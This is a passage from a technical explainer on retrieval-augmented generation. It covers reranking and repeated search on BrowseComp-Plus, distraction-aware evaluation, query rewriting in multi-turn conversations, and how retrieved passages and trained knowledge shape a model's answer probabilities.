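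Meng and colleagues measured the effect of reordering search results on BrowseComp-Plus passages. With BM25 as the first search, reordering the top 10 candidates raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.1%, and reordering the top 50 raised it to 68.9%. With Qwen3 embeddings instead, reordering the top 50 raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.9%. The model also ran fewer searches. Accuracy with the embedding search remained well below accuracy with BM25, presumably because a reranker can only promote passages that the first search found. A reranker that wrote out its reasoning did no better than simpler ones. In one case it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single phrase and misjudged the passage.

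Late interaction is a compromise between the two designs. It stores an embedding for every token of a passage, matches each query token with its most similar passage token and adds up those similarities. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) used it in *CORE* to rerank 300 candidates and to cut each chosen passage down to its most relevant snippet. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 62.6% to 70.8%. The reranking and the cutting changed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

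### Letting the model search again

A retriever that fails on a question with five conditions may do well on each condition separately. Many newer systems therefore let the language model search, read the results, write a new query and repeat until it answers. BrowseComp-Plus can measure how much this repeated searching helps because its corpus is fixed.

With Qwen3 embeddings, GPT-5 averaged 21.7 searches per question, with five results each, and found 79% of the evidence documents in at most about 109 results. A single search with the whole question found 47.7% of the evidence in its first hundred results, so most of the improvement came from better queries rather than more documents. Retrieval quality still mattered when the model could search repeatedly. Changing only the retriever, from BM25 at its default settings to Qwen3 embeddings, raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 15.5% to 36.1%.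 GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, but 35.4% when it had to search for them, so finding the evidence was much harder for that model than using it.

Newer systems have closed most of that gap. In tests by Vuong and colleagues, a specialised research model answered 4.6% of the questions without search and 80.1% with their full system, which adds search, lets the model reopen documents it has found, and removes repeated snippets. GPT-5.4 with the same system reached 94.9%, but it reached 51.3% on 232 other questions that involved searching six million Wikipedia articles. The questions differ, so corpus size may not explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size more directly by keeping the same questions and adding more than nine million web pages to the original corpus. The best embedding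 model's recall in the first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%.

The model can also do without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary command-line tools that search files for exact text. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 80.0%, compared with 69.0% with embedding search. Part of the gain may come from the software around the model, which also differed. In most cases where only the command-line version succeeded, the embedding search had found at least one document containing the answer, so the advantage seems to come from the ability to check exact details and follow them up. This advantage shrinks as the corpus grows. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, and at 400,000 it was 37.5%.

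Repeated search is expensive. Li and colleagues' runs cost about $1.70 per question with embedding search and $1.20 with the command-line tools. That is reasonable for a research task but hard to justify for looking up a council's caravan page, where one good search should be enough.

### Distracting passages and misleading scores

Engineers usually judge a retriever by its ranking, without running the generator. Mean reciprocal rank scores a search 1 if the first useful result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. Another common measure, nDCG, adds up credit for all the useful results and gives less for those further down. Both suit a person who reads from the top, skips useless results and stops reading at some point. But a language model takes in all the inserted passages, and the useless ones can affect its answer.

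Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from irrelevant passages in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, presented at the EACL language-processing conference in 2026. They define an irrelevant passage's distracting effect as the probability that a model given only the question and that passage answers instead of abstaining. They gave six models one passage with the answer and four without it. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the four were strongly rather than weakly distracting. For Llama 70B, the largest model, it fell from 90.3% to 83.5%. The usual ranking measures give both cases the same score.

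Their alternative, UDCG, rewards useful passages and subtracts for distracting ones. Each relevant passage has a positive utility, equal to the probability that the model answers when it sees that passage alone. Each irrelevant passage has a negative utility, equal to its distracting effect with a minus sign. The simple version is

UDCG = σ(average positive utility + ⅓ × average negative utility)

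where both averages are over all the inserted passages and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Take one useful passage with utility 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each of the four has a distracting effect of 0.1, the sum inside the brackets is 0.15. If each has an effect of 0.9, it is −0.06.

A version of the measure with learned weights for each position correlated with answer accuracy 36% more strongly than nDCG did, averaged over six models and five sets of questions, but the simple version, which ignores position, did almost as well. A passage's position in the prompt can affect how a model uses it, but the larger fault in the old measures seems to be that they treat all irrelevant passages as harmless.

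Choosing passages that are less likely to distract the model can also prevent errors. Trappolini and colleagues compared two ways of picking the best five of 25 retrieved passages: by relevance alone, and by utility, which also accounts for distraction. With utility, Llama 70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because it abstained more often, and its correct answers rose from 78.4% to 80.2%. These results depend on knowing exactly which passages are relevant, so a real reranker would improve answers less. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. All the tests used factual questions in English and models of at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may be harder to distract.

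Improving the retriever doesn't remove the problem. Trappolini and colleagues cite earlier work that found irrelevant passages from strong retrievers do more harm than those from weak ones. This makes sense because a strong retriever's mistakes look more like answers. A passage about school dinners is unlikely to mislead a model answering a question about caravans, but another council's caravan rules could easily do so.

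## The assembled prompt: passages, instructions and conversation history

Once the retriever has chosen its passages, software combines them with the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's latest question. Markers show the generator which text comes from the operator and which from the user, but it reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. Suppose a company's assistant searches the staff handbook. An employee has asked how much paid leave full-time staff get, and now adds, "And for part-time workers?" The generator might receive this:

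| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer the employee's latest question from the numbered passages only, and cite the passage you use. If the passages do not contain the answer, say so. |
| Passage 1 | Annual leave > Part-time staff. Part-time staff receive 5.6 days of paid leave a year for each day they work in a normal week. |
| Passage 2 | Annual leave > Full-time staff. Full-time staff receive 28 days of paid leave a year, including public holidays. |
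| Passage 3 | Pensions > Part-time staff. Part-time staff may join the pension scheme on the same terms as full-time staff. |
| Conversation so far | The employee asked how much paid leave full-time staff get, and the assistant answered that they get 28 days a year. |
| Latest question | And for part-time workers? |

This table summarises the earlier turns, but most systems insert them word for word. A good answer would give the rule in passage 1, cite it, and perhaps add that someone who works three days a week gets 16.8 days. The generator needs the conversation to produce this answer, because passages 1 and 3 both concern part-time staff and only the earlier question shows that the employee is asking about leave.

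The order of the parts varies. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, put the instructions first, then the conversation, then five passages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, put the passages at the end of the instructions, followed by the conversation.

### What the instructions change

The wording of the instructions matters most when the passages don't contain the answer. In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) told models to answer from the documents in under 150 words, and to reply "I do not have specific information" if the documents didn't contain the answer. Handa and Azad let the model fall back on its own knowledge. If the handbook had no rule on part-time leave, a model given the first prompt should say it lacks the information, while a model given the second might state the legal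 minimum in a country that may not be the employee's.

Lupart and colleagues didn't tell their model what to do when the evidence was missing. Their search ranked second of 38 in a competition, but their answers ranked 20th of 29. They say this was mainly because their system wasn't set up to handle unanswerable questions. Even when the prompt includes such an instruction, the model may not follow it. Rosenthal and colleagues also told models to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but most still tended to pick one plausible reading and answer that.

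### Space, order and number of passages

The parts of a prompt share a limited context window. Five passages of 512 tokens take up 2,560 tokens, and eight earlier answers of 150 words add about 1,600 more. That total would have been a serious problem for AlignmentSearch, which kept only four past queries and one past answer, but large models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. Smaller components can still run out of room. *Caraman at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Caraman and Silaghi, 2026) prepares search queries with a model that reads at most 2,048 tokens, which a conversation of more than ten turns could exceed.

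Extra text in the prompt can also draw the model's attention away from the useful passage. When a typical language model computes a new token, each of its attention calculations assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. Any weight on the extra text therefore leaves less for the passage, although a well-trained model gives most irrelevant text very little.

In 2023, researchers found that models used information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". The effect seems to matter much less with real search results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) first reproduced it in a controlled test that gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, one passage with the answer and four weakly distracting ones. Accuracy was 82.7% with the useful passage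 last, 80.8% with it first and 79.0% with it second. Replacing one weak distractor with a strong one lowered accuracy by six to seven points on average, more than moving the useful passage did.

Cuconasu and colleagues then took the five top-ranked passages from an actual search and arranged them in five ways, including at random, best first, and best nearest the question. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. It varied more for the small Qwen model, from 68.5% to 71.7%, but no arrangement differed significantly from random order for any of the four models tested. They explain that useful passages and strong distractors both tend to rank near the top, so any rule that moves top-ranked passages to a favoured position moves both kinds there.

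An operator therefore gains more by removing a misleading passage than by rearranging the rest. The same study found little reason to insert more than about ten passages, because further results were mostly irrelevant. However, it used questions about single facts. A question with evidence in six documents needs at least six passages, and a request to summarise a company's whole leave policy may need many more.

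### Whole documents instead of retrieved passages

If the corpus is small enough, the operator can skip retrieval and put all of it in the prompt. A staff handbook of 20,000 words comes to roughly 27,000 tokens, which any current large model can read at once. This avoids the risk that a search will miss the passage on part-time leave, or that splitting the text into passages will separate a rule from its exception. The model can also check the entire handbook before reporting that it doesn't cover a topic.

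The drawback is that the model has to process the whole corpus for every question. The largest corpus that Handa and Azad searched holds about 966,000 tokens, just under the million that some current models accept. Five average passages from it total about 400 tokens, so inserting the whole corpus would mean processing more than 2,000 times as much text. Providers can store and reuse the computation for a prompt's opening if it stays the same, which reduces the work as long as the corpus comes before the conversation. GOV.UK Chat's corpus would still be too large to fit. Even if its 700,000 passages averaged only 100 tokens, they would fill 70 prompts of a million tokens each.

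For a large corpus, the practical compromise is to search for passages and then insert the full documents they come from. Strong models can handle several documents at a time. GPT-4.1 did so on BrowseComp-Plus, though Chen and colleagues gave it only the supporting documents, without the irrelevant ones a search would have added. Inserting the full page would have kept the exception for conservation areas next to the council's caravan rule. Inserting the full document makes less sense for a 300-page report with one relevant paragraph.

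### Turning a follow-up into a search query

If an employee asks about leave and then asks "And for part-time workers?", the generator can interpret the second question using the earlier turns in its prompt. But the retriever runs before the generator, and in the simplest design it receives only the latest message. Because that message doesn't mention leave, the search may return passages on part-time pensions, part-time sick pay and overtime. The generator then has the context to interpret the question but no passage that answers it.

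One remedy is to join all the user's turns into a single query: "How much paid leave do full-time staff get? And for part-time workers?" This supplies the missing word and will probably find both leave passages. It works less well after ten turns about parking, expenses and sick pay, because the query then covers all those subjects.

The other common remedy is query rewriting, in which a language model reads the conversation and turns the latest message into a question that makes sense alone, such as "How much paid leave do part-time workers get?" Lupart and colleagues instructed their rewriter to use earlier turns only to resolve references and ambiguity, and not to answer the question or add facts. Rewriting needs an extra model call before the search can start. If the rewritten question is mistakenly about pensions, the passage on leave may never reach the prompt, and the generator can't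 repair that error.

Studies differ on whether it is better to search with the joined turns or with only the latest one. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, reports that searching with the latest turn alone worked better than using the full conversation, all the user's turns, or parts of the conversation. Handa and Azad found that joined turns gave better answers with six of their seven retrievers. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of conversation. Handa and Azad's users spread a single question over several turns, so every turn stayed relevant. In MTRAG, each turn usually asked something new, and only 17.7% of the questions depended on earlier turns for their meaning.

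On the newer MTRAG-UN conversations, every retriever that Rosenthal and colleagues tested did better with a rewritten question than with the latest turn. In these conversations, 45.7% of the questions depended on earlier turns. With BM25, the share of relevant passages in the first five results rose from 29% to 36%. With Elser, a retriever that weights words and can also match related ones, it rose from 40% to 49%. Elser's share rose from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns. It also rose for questions that made sense alone, from 40% to 46%, perhaps because the rewriter replaced casual wording with more specific terms.

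### What worked at SemEval-2026 Task 8

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. Its 2026 programme included a task on multi-turn retrieval-augmented generation, with 366,479 passages from four fixed English corpora: Wikipedia articles, IBM technical documentation, posts from a finance forum and US government pages. Thirty-eight teams entered the retrieval part, in which a system read a conversation and returned the ten best passages for the conversation's last question. The organisers ranked the teams by nDCG over the first five passages.

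*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) describes the winning system, and *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes the third-place system. Every system in this table rewrote the question.

| Place | Team | Search query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Athanasiou and colleagues | Five different rewrites | 0.578 |
| 2 | Lupart and colleagues | One rewrite | 0.548 |
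| 3 | Meng and Ilvovsky | Latest turn joined to one rewrite | 0.545 |
| 8 | Caraman and Silaghi | One rewrite | 0.531 |
| – | Organisers' best baseline | One rewrite | 0.480 |

The teams' retrievers and rerankers differed too, so each team's own tests on the practice conversations give a better idea of what rewriting adds. Meng and Ilvovsky scored 0.351 with the latest turn, 0.394 with the organisers' rewrites and 0.414 with their own. Joining the latest turn to the rewrite added only 0.0006 to that score, but it improved the final answers slightly more, from 0.581 to 0.592 on the competition's combined measure of quality and faithfulness. Caraman and Silaghi raised their score from 0.371 to 0.422 with a simple rewrite.

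Of the winners' five rewrites, one only resolved references such as "it", one used the corpus's vocabulary, one was an imagined passage containing the answer, one spelled out the user's need step by step, and one was a list of keywords. On the practice conversations, the share of relevant passages in the first five results was 48.3% without rewriting, 52.7% with the simplest rewrite and 60.7% with all five.

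More queries don't always help. When Caraman and Silaghi searched with three versions of each question and merged the results, their score fell to 0.350, lower than with no rewriting. Meng and Ilvovsky found that keyword lists and imagined passages made their search worse. Athanasiou and colleagues used both, but they first merged the results of the three most erratic rewrites into one list, so that these couldn't outweigh the two dependable ones. They also had a much larger rewriting model than Caraman and Silaghi and searched with Elser. Elser may have had an advantage, because the benchmark's makers had used it to find passages while writing the conversations.

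Rewriting didn't solve every problem with long conversations. Meng and Ilvovsky found that the worst failures were concentrated after the fifth turn. Lupart and colleagues saw no clear decline in retrieval as conversations grew longer, but the answers got worse, which suggests the generator also has trouble with a long history.

The other parts of the competition scored the answers. Given the right passages, the winning system, described in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), scored 0.783, and the best baseline scored 0.639. The system collected answers from seven models and used GPT-4o-mini to pick one for each question. Athanasiou and colleagues' system scored 0.770 with the right passages but 0.541 when it had to find them. They attribute the drop mainly to the system being poor at detecting when the passages held no answer.

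### Questions revealed over several turns

Handa and Azad measured how much worse an assistant performs when a user reveals a question bit by bit. They took 750 multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document, used GPT-4o-mini to split each into a series of clues, and reviewed the clues by hand. GPT-4o-mini then played the user and revealed one clue per turn. Handa and Azad tested ten language models with seven retrievers and without retrieval, on fixed corpora of 6,324 to 11,693 passages. They ran each conversation five times, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations.

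They scored answers by token-level F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "October 7, 2008" and the answer is "October 2008", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

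When the user asked the full question in one turn, the average F1 across all models and retrievers was 43.6 out of 100. When the clues were spread over several turns, F1 fell by 11.7% if the retriever searched with all the user's turns joined, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest turn. Each conversation was scored on its best attempt, so the multi-turn scores were lower even though the assistants often had several chances to answer. F1 also fell by 17% without retrieval, from 23.0 to 19.0, so some of the loss is unrelated to search.

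Answers also became less consistent. Handa and Azad defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of F1 over the five runs for each question. This gap grew 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, when all turns were searched. The 90th percentile fell by only 1.9 points and the 10th by 8.2, so the assistants could often still answer well, but less dependably.

#### Two kinds of failure

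To find the causes, Handa and Azad added a condition in which the user gave all the clues as a list in a single turn. The drop in F1 from the full question to the list measures the loss from rewording, and the drop from the list to the conversation measures the effect of spreading the clues over several turns. In this table, a minus sign means that F1 rose.

| Retriever | F1, full question | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total loss, all turns searched | Total loss, latest turn searched |
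|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Embedding search | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

In the "lost in translation" failure, the rewording makes the search worse. BM25 found 45.6% of the supporting passages with the full question but only 18.6% with the list of clues. When it searched again at every turn, it found 35.3% over a whole conversation, which explains why its F1 partly recovered.

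HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 lost much less from rewording. All three use a language model to pick out the names or keywords in a query, then search a graph of the people, places and things that the corpus mentions. The clues keep the names from the original question, so changing the surrounding words makes little difference.

In the other failure, "lost in conversation", the search finds the evidence but the model doesn't combine it into a correct answer. Handa and Azad compared 54,876 pairs of runs, one with the full question and one with the conversation, where both runs had retrieved every supporting passage. F1 was 73.7 with the full question and 62.1 in the conversation. The gap ranged from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3 14B.

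The design of the prompt may account for part of that gap. At each turn, the model received the conversation so far and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches. By the last turn, a fact from the second search was available only if the assistant had repeated it in a reply. Keeping the earlier passages in the prompt might narrow the gap, but Handa and Azad didn't test this.

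In one example, the full question asks when the *Real Housewives* series set in the largest city in WEKL's home state started. The user first said only that they wanted to know when a certain series started, and a search with that sentence returned five useless pages, including one about a Taiwanese temple. The next clue named *The Real Housewives*. The search found the New York and Atlanta series, and Llama 3.3 70B mentioned both starting dates but chose New York's. After the last clue, the search found a page on WEKL, a radio station in Georgia, but nothing about either series. The model then gave the correct date for Atlanta, most likely because its earlier reply contained that date. A generator's past answers can preserve evidence in this way, but a mistaken answer can also compete with new passages.

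#### Why the best retriever lost most, and what helped

HippoRAG2 had the highest score on full questions and the largest average loss in conversation. It compares the query's text with facts from the corpus, so it does better with a precisely worded question and worse when the wording changes. BM25, RAPTOR and ordinary embedding search also lost points from rewording, but repeated searches made up more of their loss. HippoRAG2's high starting score also contributed to its larger loss. When all turns were searched, it lost 6.8 points, or 13% of its original score, while BM25 lost 6.5 points, or 18%.

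Handa and Azad then tried repeating the earlier clues with three of the language models, either in one final summary or at every turn. When the retriever searched with the latest turn, which now contained the repeated clues, HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 recovered 92% to 123% of their loss, so some scores exceeded those for the full question. A final summary recovered only 7% to 39% for the other four. Repeating the clues at every turn recovered 38% to 49% for HippoRAG2, RAPTOR and embedding search, but it made BM25's results worse.

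These repetitions restated the clues as a list, the same wording that had already harmed the other four retrievers. A rewriter like those used at SemEval would instead try to produce one natural question, perhaps close to the original. Handa and Azad deliberately left out such a rewriter, so an assistant that has one may lose less than they reported.

GPT-4o-mini also simulated the users, with instructions to be brief, never ask questions and reveal at most one clue per turn. About 41% of the assistants' replies in the main test were requests for clarification. If an assistant asked a real person which series they meant, the person might just say "the Atlanta one".

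## Conditioning: how inserted text changes the probabilities of an answer

A finished prompt affects the answer by changing how probable each possible next token is. For a context *c* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the generator's probability of writing that answer is

*p*(*y* | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so every factor is conditioned on the context and on the tokens already written. A passage influences an answer if adding it to the context changes the answer's probability.

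Suppose the employee asks how much paid leave full-time staff get. Without any passages, the generator gives "28 days" a probability of 0.40, because that is the legal minimum in Britain. With the handbook's rule in the prompt, it gives 0.97, so the passage has raised the probability by 0.57. If the probability had been 0.97 both times, the passage would have had no influence on this answer. An answer that matches a passage may therefore still have come from parametric knowledge.

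Researchers can measure how the passages influence an answer by running the model with and without them. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a way to do this at every token. The method attributes tokens that appear in the passages to the context, and tokens that the model would likely generate without the passages to parametric knowledge. The token "28" could meet both conditions, in which case the comparison can't show where it came from.

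### The weighted sum in the original method

In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the generator read one passage at a time. The system combined the results in a weighted average that favoured the passages closest to the question:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*z*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a passage, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The weight *w*(*z*) is proportional to exp(*s*(*x*, *z*)), where *s* is the inner product of the two embeddings.

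Suppose the search returns two passages with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The generator gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it reads the first passage and 0.2 when it reads the second. The probability of A is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

If an editor deletes the first passage and nothing replaces it, the second passage takes all the weight and the probability of A falls to 0.2.

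The first passage supplied 0.63 of A's probability of 0.69, or 91%, a share that statisticians call the passage's posterior probability. If A is the correct answer, a small increase in the first passage's score raises the logarithm of A's probability at a rate of 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21, the posterior minus the passage's weight. Training therefore moved the question's embedding towards passages that had helped, without anyone having to label them as relevant. When Lewis and colleagues switched off this part of the training, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

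This formula treats each passage as a possible source for the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that takes the average afresh at every token:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Π [ Σ *w*(*z*) × *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁) ]

The symbol Π means multiplying together the bracketed averages for all the tokens. The difference matters when an answer combines facts from two passages. Suppose the answer has two tokens. The first passage gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the weights are still 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging over whole answers gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.09. Averaging at each token gives 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22. In the experiments, the token version was better at writing quiz questions, which often contain two separate facts. On Natural Questions, the two versions scored almost the same, with 44.1% for the token version and 44.5%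 for the whole-answer version.

### What changes when the passages share one context

Most assistants now put all the chosen passages in one prompt and run the generator on it once. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, call this "concatenative" retrieval-augmented generation. The generator computes

*p*(*y* | instructions, history, question, *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₖ)

The retrieval scores determine which passages enter the prompt, and often their order, but they no longer appear in the formula as weights on the answer. In the example with two passages, the prompt doesn't show that the search favoured the first by 7 to 3. The new probability of A could lie between the old figures of 0.9 and 0.2 or outside them, and the only way to find out is to run the model on both passages together.

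The generator thus receives no measure of how well each passage matched the query. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, illustrates the scores with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing has a similarity of 65%, one that names Neil Armstrong has 43%, and one about eating a moon cake has 28%. A developer can set a minimum score, but every passage above it is added to the prompt in the same way, whatever its score. Anthropic's *Search results* describes a format for passing retrieved text to Claude, with fields for the source, title and text but none for a score. A developer could write the score into the text, though the model may not have learned what a similarity of 43% implies.

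The loss is smaller than it may seem, partly because a capable model can identify the moon cake as irrelevant from the text alone. *AttnComp* (2025) found that in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, some components in the middle layers gave noticeably more attention to relevant evidence. The scores were also an imperfect guide. In the earlier caravan example, the weights would have favoured the passage that only repeated the resident's question. And because the weights only compare passages with one another, they would not show whether every passage was a poor match.

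Joining the passages also lets the model reason across them, an advantage described in *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025). If splitting has separated the council's caravan rule from its exception for conservation areas, a generator needs to read the two passages together to work out that the exception applies. Averaging the answers it gives from each passage separately won't connect the rule to the exception.

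Weighting can still help when the assistant retrieves many documents and one of them is enough. Chen, Mei and colleagues tested a version of the weighted sum on questions about images, with Wikipedia as the corpus. A small trained network sets the initial weights, and the system revises them after each token to favour the documents that best predicted the answer so far. In the worked example, the weights would move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.91 and 0.09 once the system had written A. With 50 documents, their model scored 71.8, compared with 55.5 for the same base model fine-tuned to read the documents together. The second model had trained on only five documents at a time, which may partly explain its lower score, but even with five documents it scored only 59.4.

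Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a different weight, based on the model's own judgement of each document. They ask the model whether the document contains enough information to answer the question and compute

*q* = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

They combine *q* with a measure of how strongly the document favours one next token over the others. Their method had the best average score among those they compared, but it probably fails to detect some outdated documents. Their test includes documents that give an old figure in the present tense, with only the date to show that it is old. Judged on its own, such a document would look sufficient. Finding the error requires comparing its date with the newer document's, which is easier when both are read together.

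### How context and trained knowledge meet inside the model

A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to write. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers associate them with recalling facts from training. Both kinds add their output to the same list of numbers, which the model finally converts into probabilities for the next token. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) notes that the model has no explicit awareness of where a token came from.

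A much simplified calculation shows the effect of this addition. Suppose another employer's handbook gives staff 30 days of leave. The passage adds 3 points to the score of "30", and the model's training adds 2 points to the score of "28". The model assigns probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of the scores, so if these are the only candidates, "30" gets 73% and "28" gets 27%. If the passage added 6 points, "30" would get 98%. The passage can outweigh the trained fact, but the trained fact still affects the probabilities.

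The best evidence on how models copy from a context concerns attention heads called "retrieval heads". In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding one sentence in a long, otherwise irrelevant document. They counted a head as retrieving when it attended most to a token in that sentence and the model wrote that token next. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads did this at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% on average were active at both. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the researchers disabled up to 20 of the heads active at each step. It fell much less when they disabled a similar number of heads that retrieve often on average.

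That experiment is good evidence that copying depends on a small, changing group of heads. It is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, which paraphrase and combine passages, because the definition covers only exact copying.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) introduced the terms "context heads" and "memory heads" for, roughly, attention heads that favor the inserted text and those that favor what the model learned in training. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that heads can switch between these roles. They gave the small model Gemma-2b false statements about capital cities, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph. Of the four heads with the strongest effect in the single-sentence test, two had the opposite effect with a paragraph. Disabling one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 13 points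 with the single sentence and lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

The effects of disabling attention heads were also not additive. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so disabling a head changes what later heads do. An engineer therefore can't make a model faithful to its passages simply by switching off its memory heads.

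Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for the stage at which a model's choice between a false answer in the context and the memorised one becomes visible. They converted the running list of numbers into token probabilities after every layer, and found that the two answers' probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. How often models prefer a passage that contradicts what they memorised is a separate question, and depends heavily on the passage.

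### The Hemingway example

A model can also use both retrieved passages and parametric knowledge within a single phrase. In one of Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the system received the word "Hemingway" and had to write a quiz clue with that answer. It retrieved five passages, one of which mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. The clue it wrote named both novels.

The researchers computed each passage's posterior probability at every token. The passage with *The Sun Also Rises* had a high posterior when the system wrote "Sun", and another passage did at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the posterior flattened, meaning that no passage was much better than the others at predicting what came next, probably because the generator could already complete the titles without the passages.

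To check this, Lewis and colleagues gave the opening of the clue to a similar model without retrieval. Given "The Sun", the model completed the title correctly, but it repeated *The Sun Also Rises* where the sentence needed a second novel. Given the clue up to the "A" of the second title, it wrote *A Farewell to Arms*. Both titles were stored in the model's parameters, but it needed a prompt to produce the second one. In the full system, the retrieved passage provided that prompt, and most of the words came from the parameters.

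This is a single example with famous titles, so it can't show how often such completion happens, but it illustrates why a citation can mislead readers about where the words came from. A reader who finds *A Farewell to Arms* in the cited passage would assume that the system had copied the whole title from there. That assumption would be harmless here. But if a handbook refers to "the statutory minimum" without giving a figure, the generator may supply one from memory, and the figure may be out of date or belong to another country.

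### Influence without a guarantee

Conditioning on a passage doesn't force the answer to follow it. The exponential of any finite score is above zero, so a passage can make a contrary answer very improbable but can't rule it out. Even a small chance of departing from the passages adds up over a long answer. If the chance were 0.1% at each token, about 26% of 300-token answers would contain at least one departure. The real rate varies from token to token, and many departures would be harmless.

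A model instructed to answer only from the retrieved passages can still depart from them. The instruction is also text in the context, so it works as the passages do, by changing the probabilities of an answer. It makes departures less likely, often much less likely.

Some systems restrict part of their output to text copied from a source. For example, some programs can only select a span of words from a document. In Anthropic's citation format, the quotation attached to a claim is an exact copy of text that the developer supplied. This guarantees the quotation's wording, but the model still writes the claim freely, so the claim may not be grounded in the quotation.

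Engineers can also strengthen the influence without turning it into a rule. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods that Li, Khondaker and colleagues used for comparison, runs the model with and without the passages and favours the tokens that the passages made more likely. In its basic form, the new probability of a token is proportional to

*p*(with passages) × [ *p*(with passages) / *p*(without passages) ]^α

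where α sets the strength. Suppose "30 days" has a probability of 0.6 with the handbook and 0.1 without it, while "28 days" has 0.4 and 0.9. With α at 1, the probability of "30 days" rises from 60% to 95%. The method would boost a mistake in the handbook just as strongly.

Even irrelevant text can change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on six language models. In over 60% of cases, an irrelevant passage led a model to disregard a correct answer that it gave without the passage. Current models may well be steadier, but more recently Fouilhé and colleagues still found large and erratic effects. They placed a false statement about a capital city in the prompt, then inserted about 128 tokens on plant cells before the question. In one model, Pythia 2.8B, this filler raised the share of answers that followed the false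 statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, it lowered that share by as much as 28 and 39 points. Rewording the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. The prompts were artificial and many of the models were small, but models that simply followed a rule to answer from the context wouldn't produce these results.

### Does the assistant only summarise its sources?

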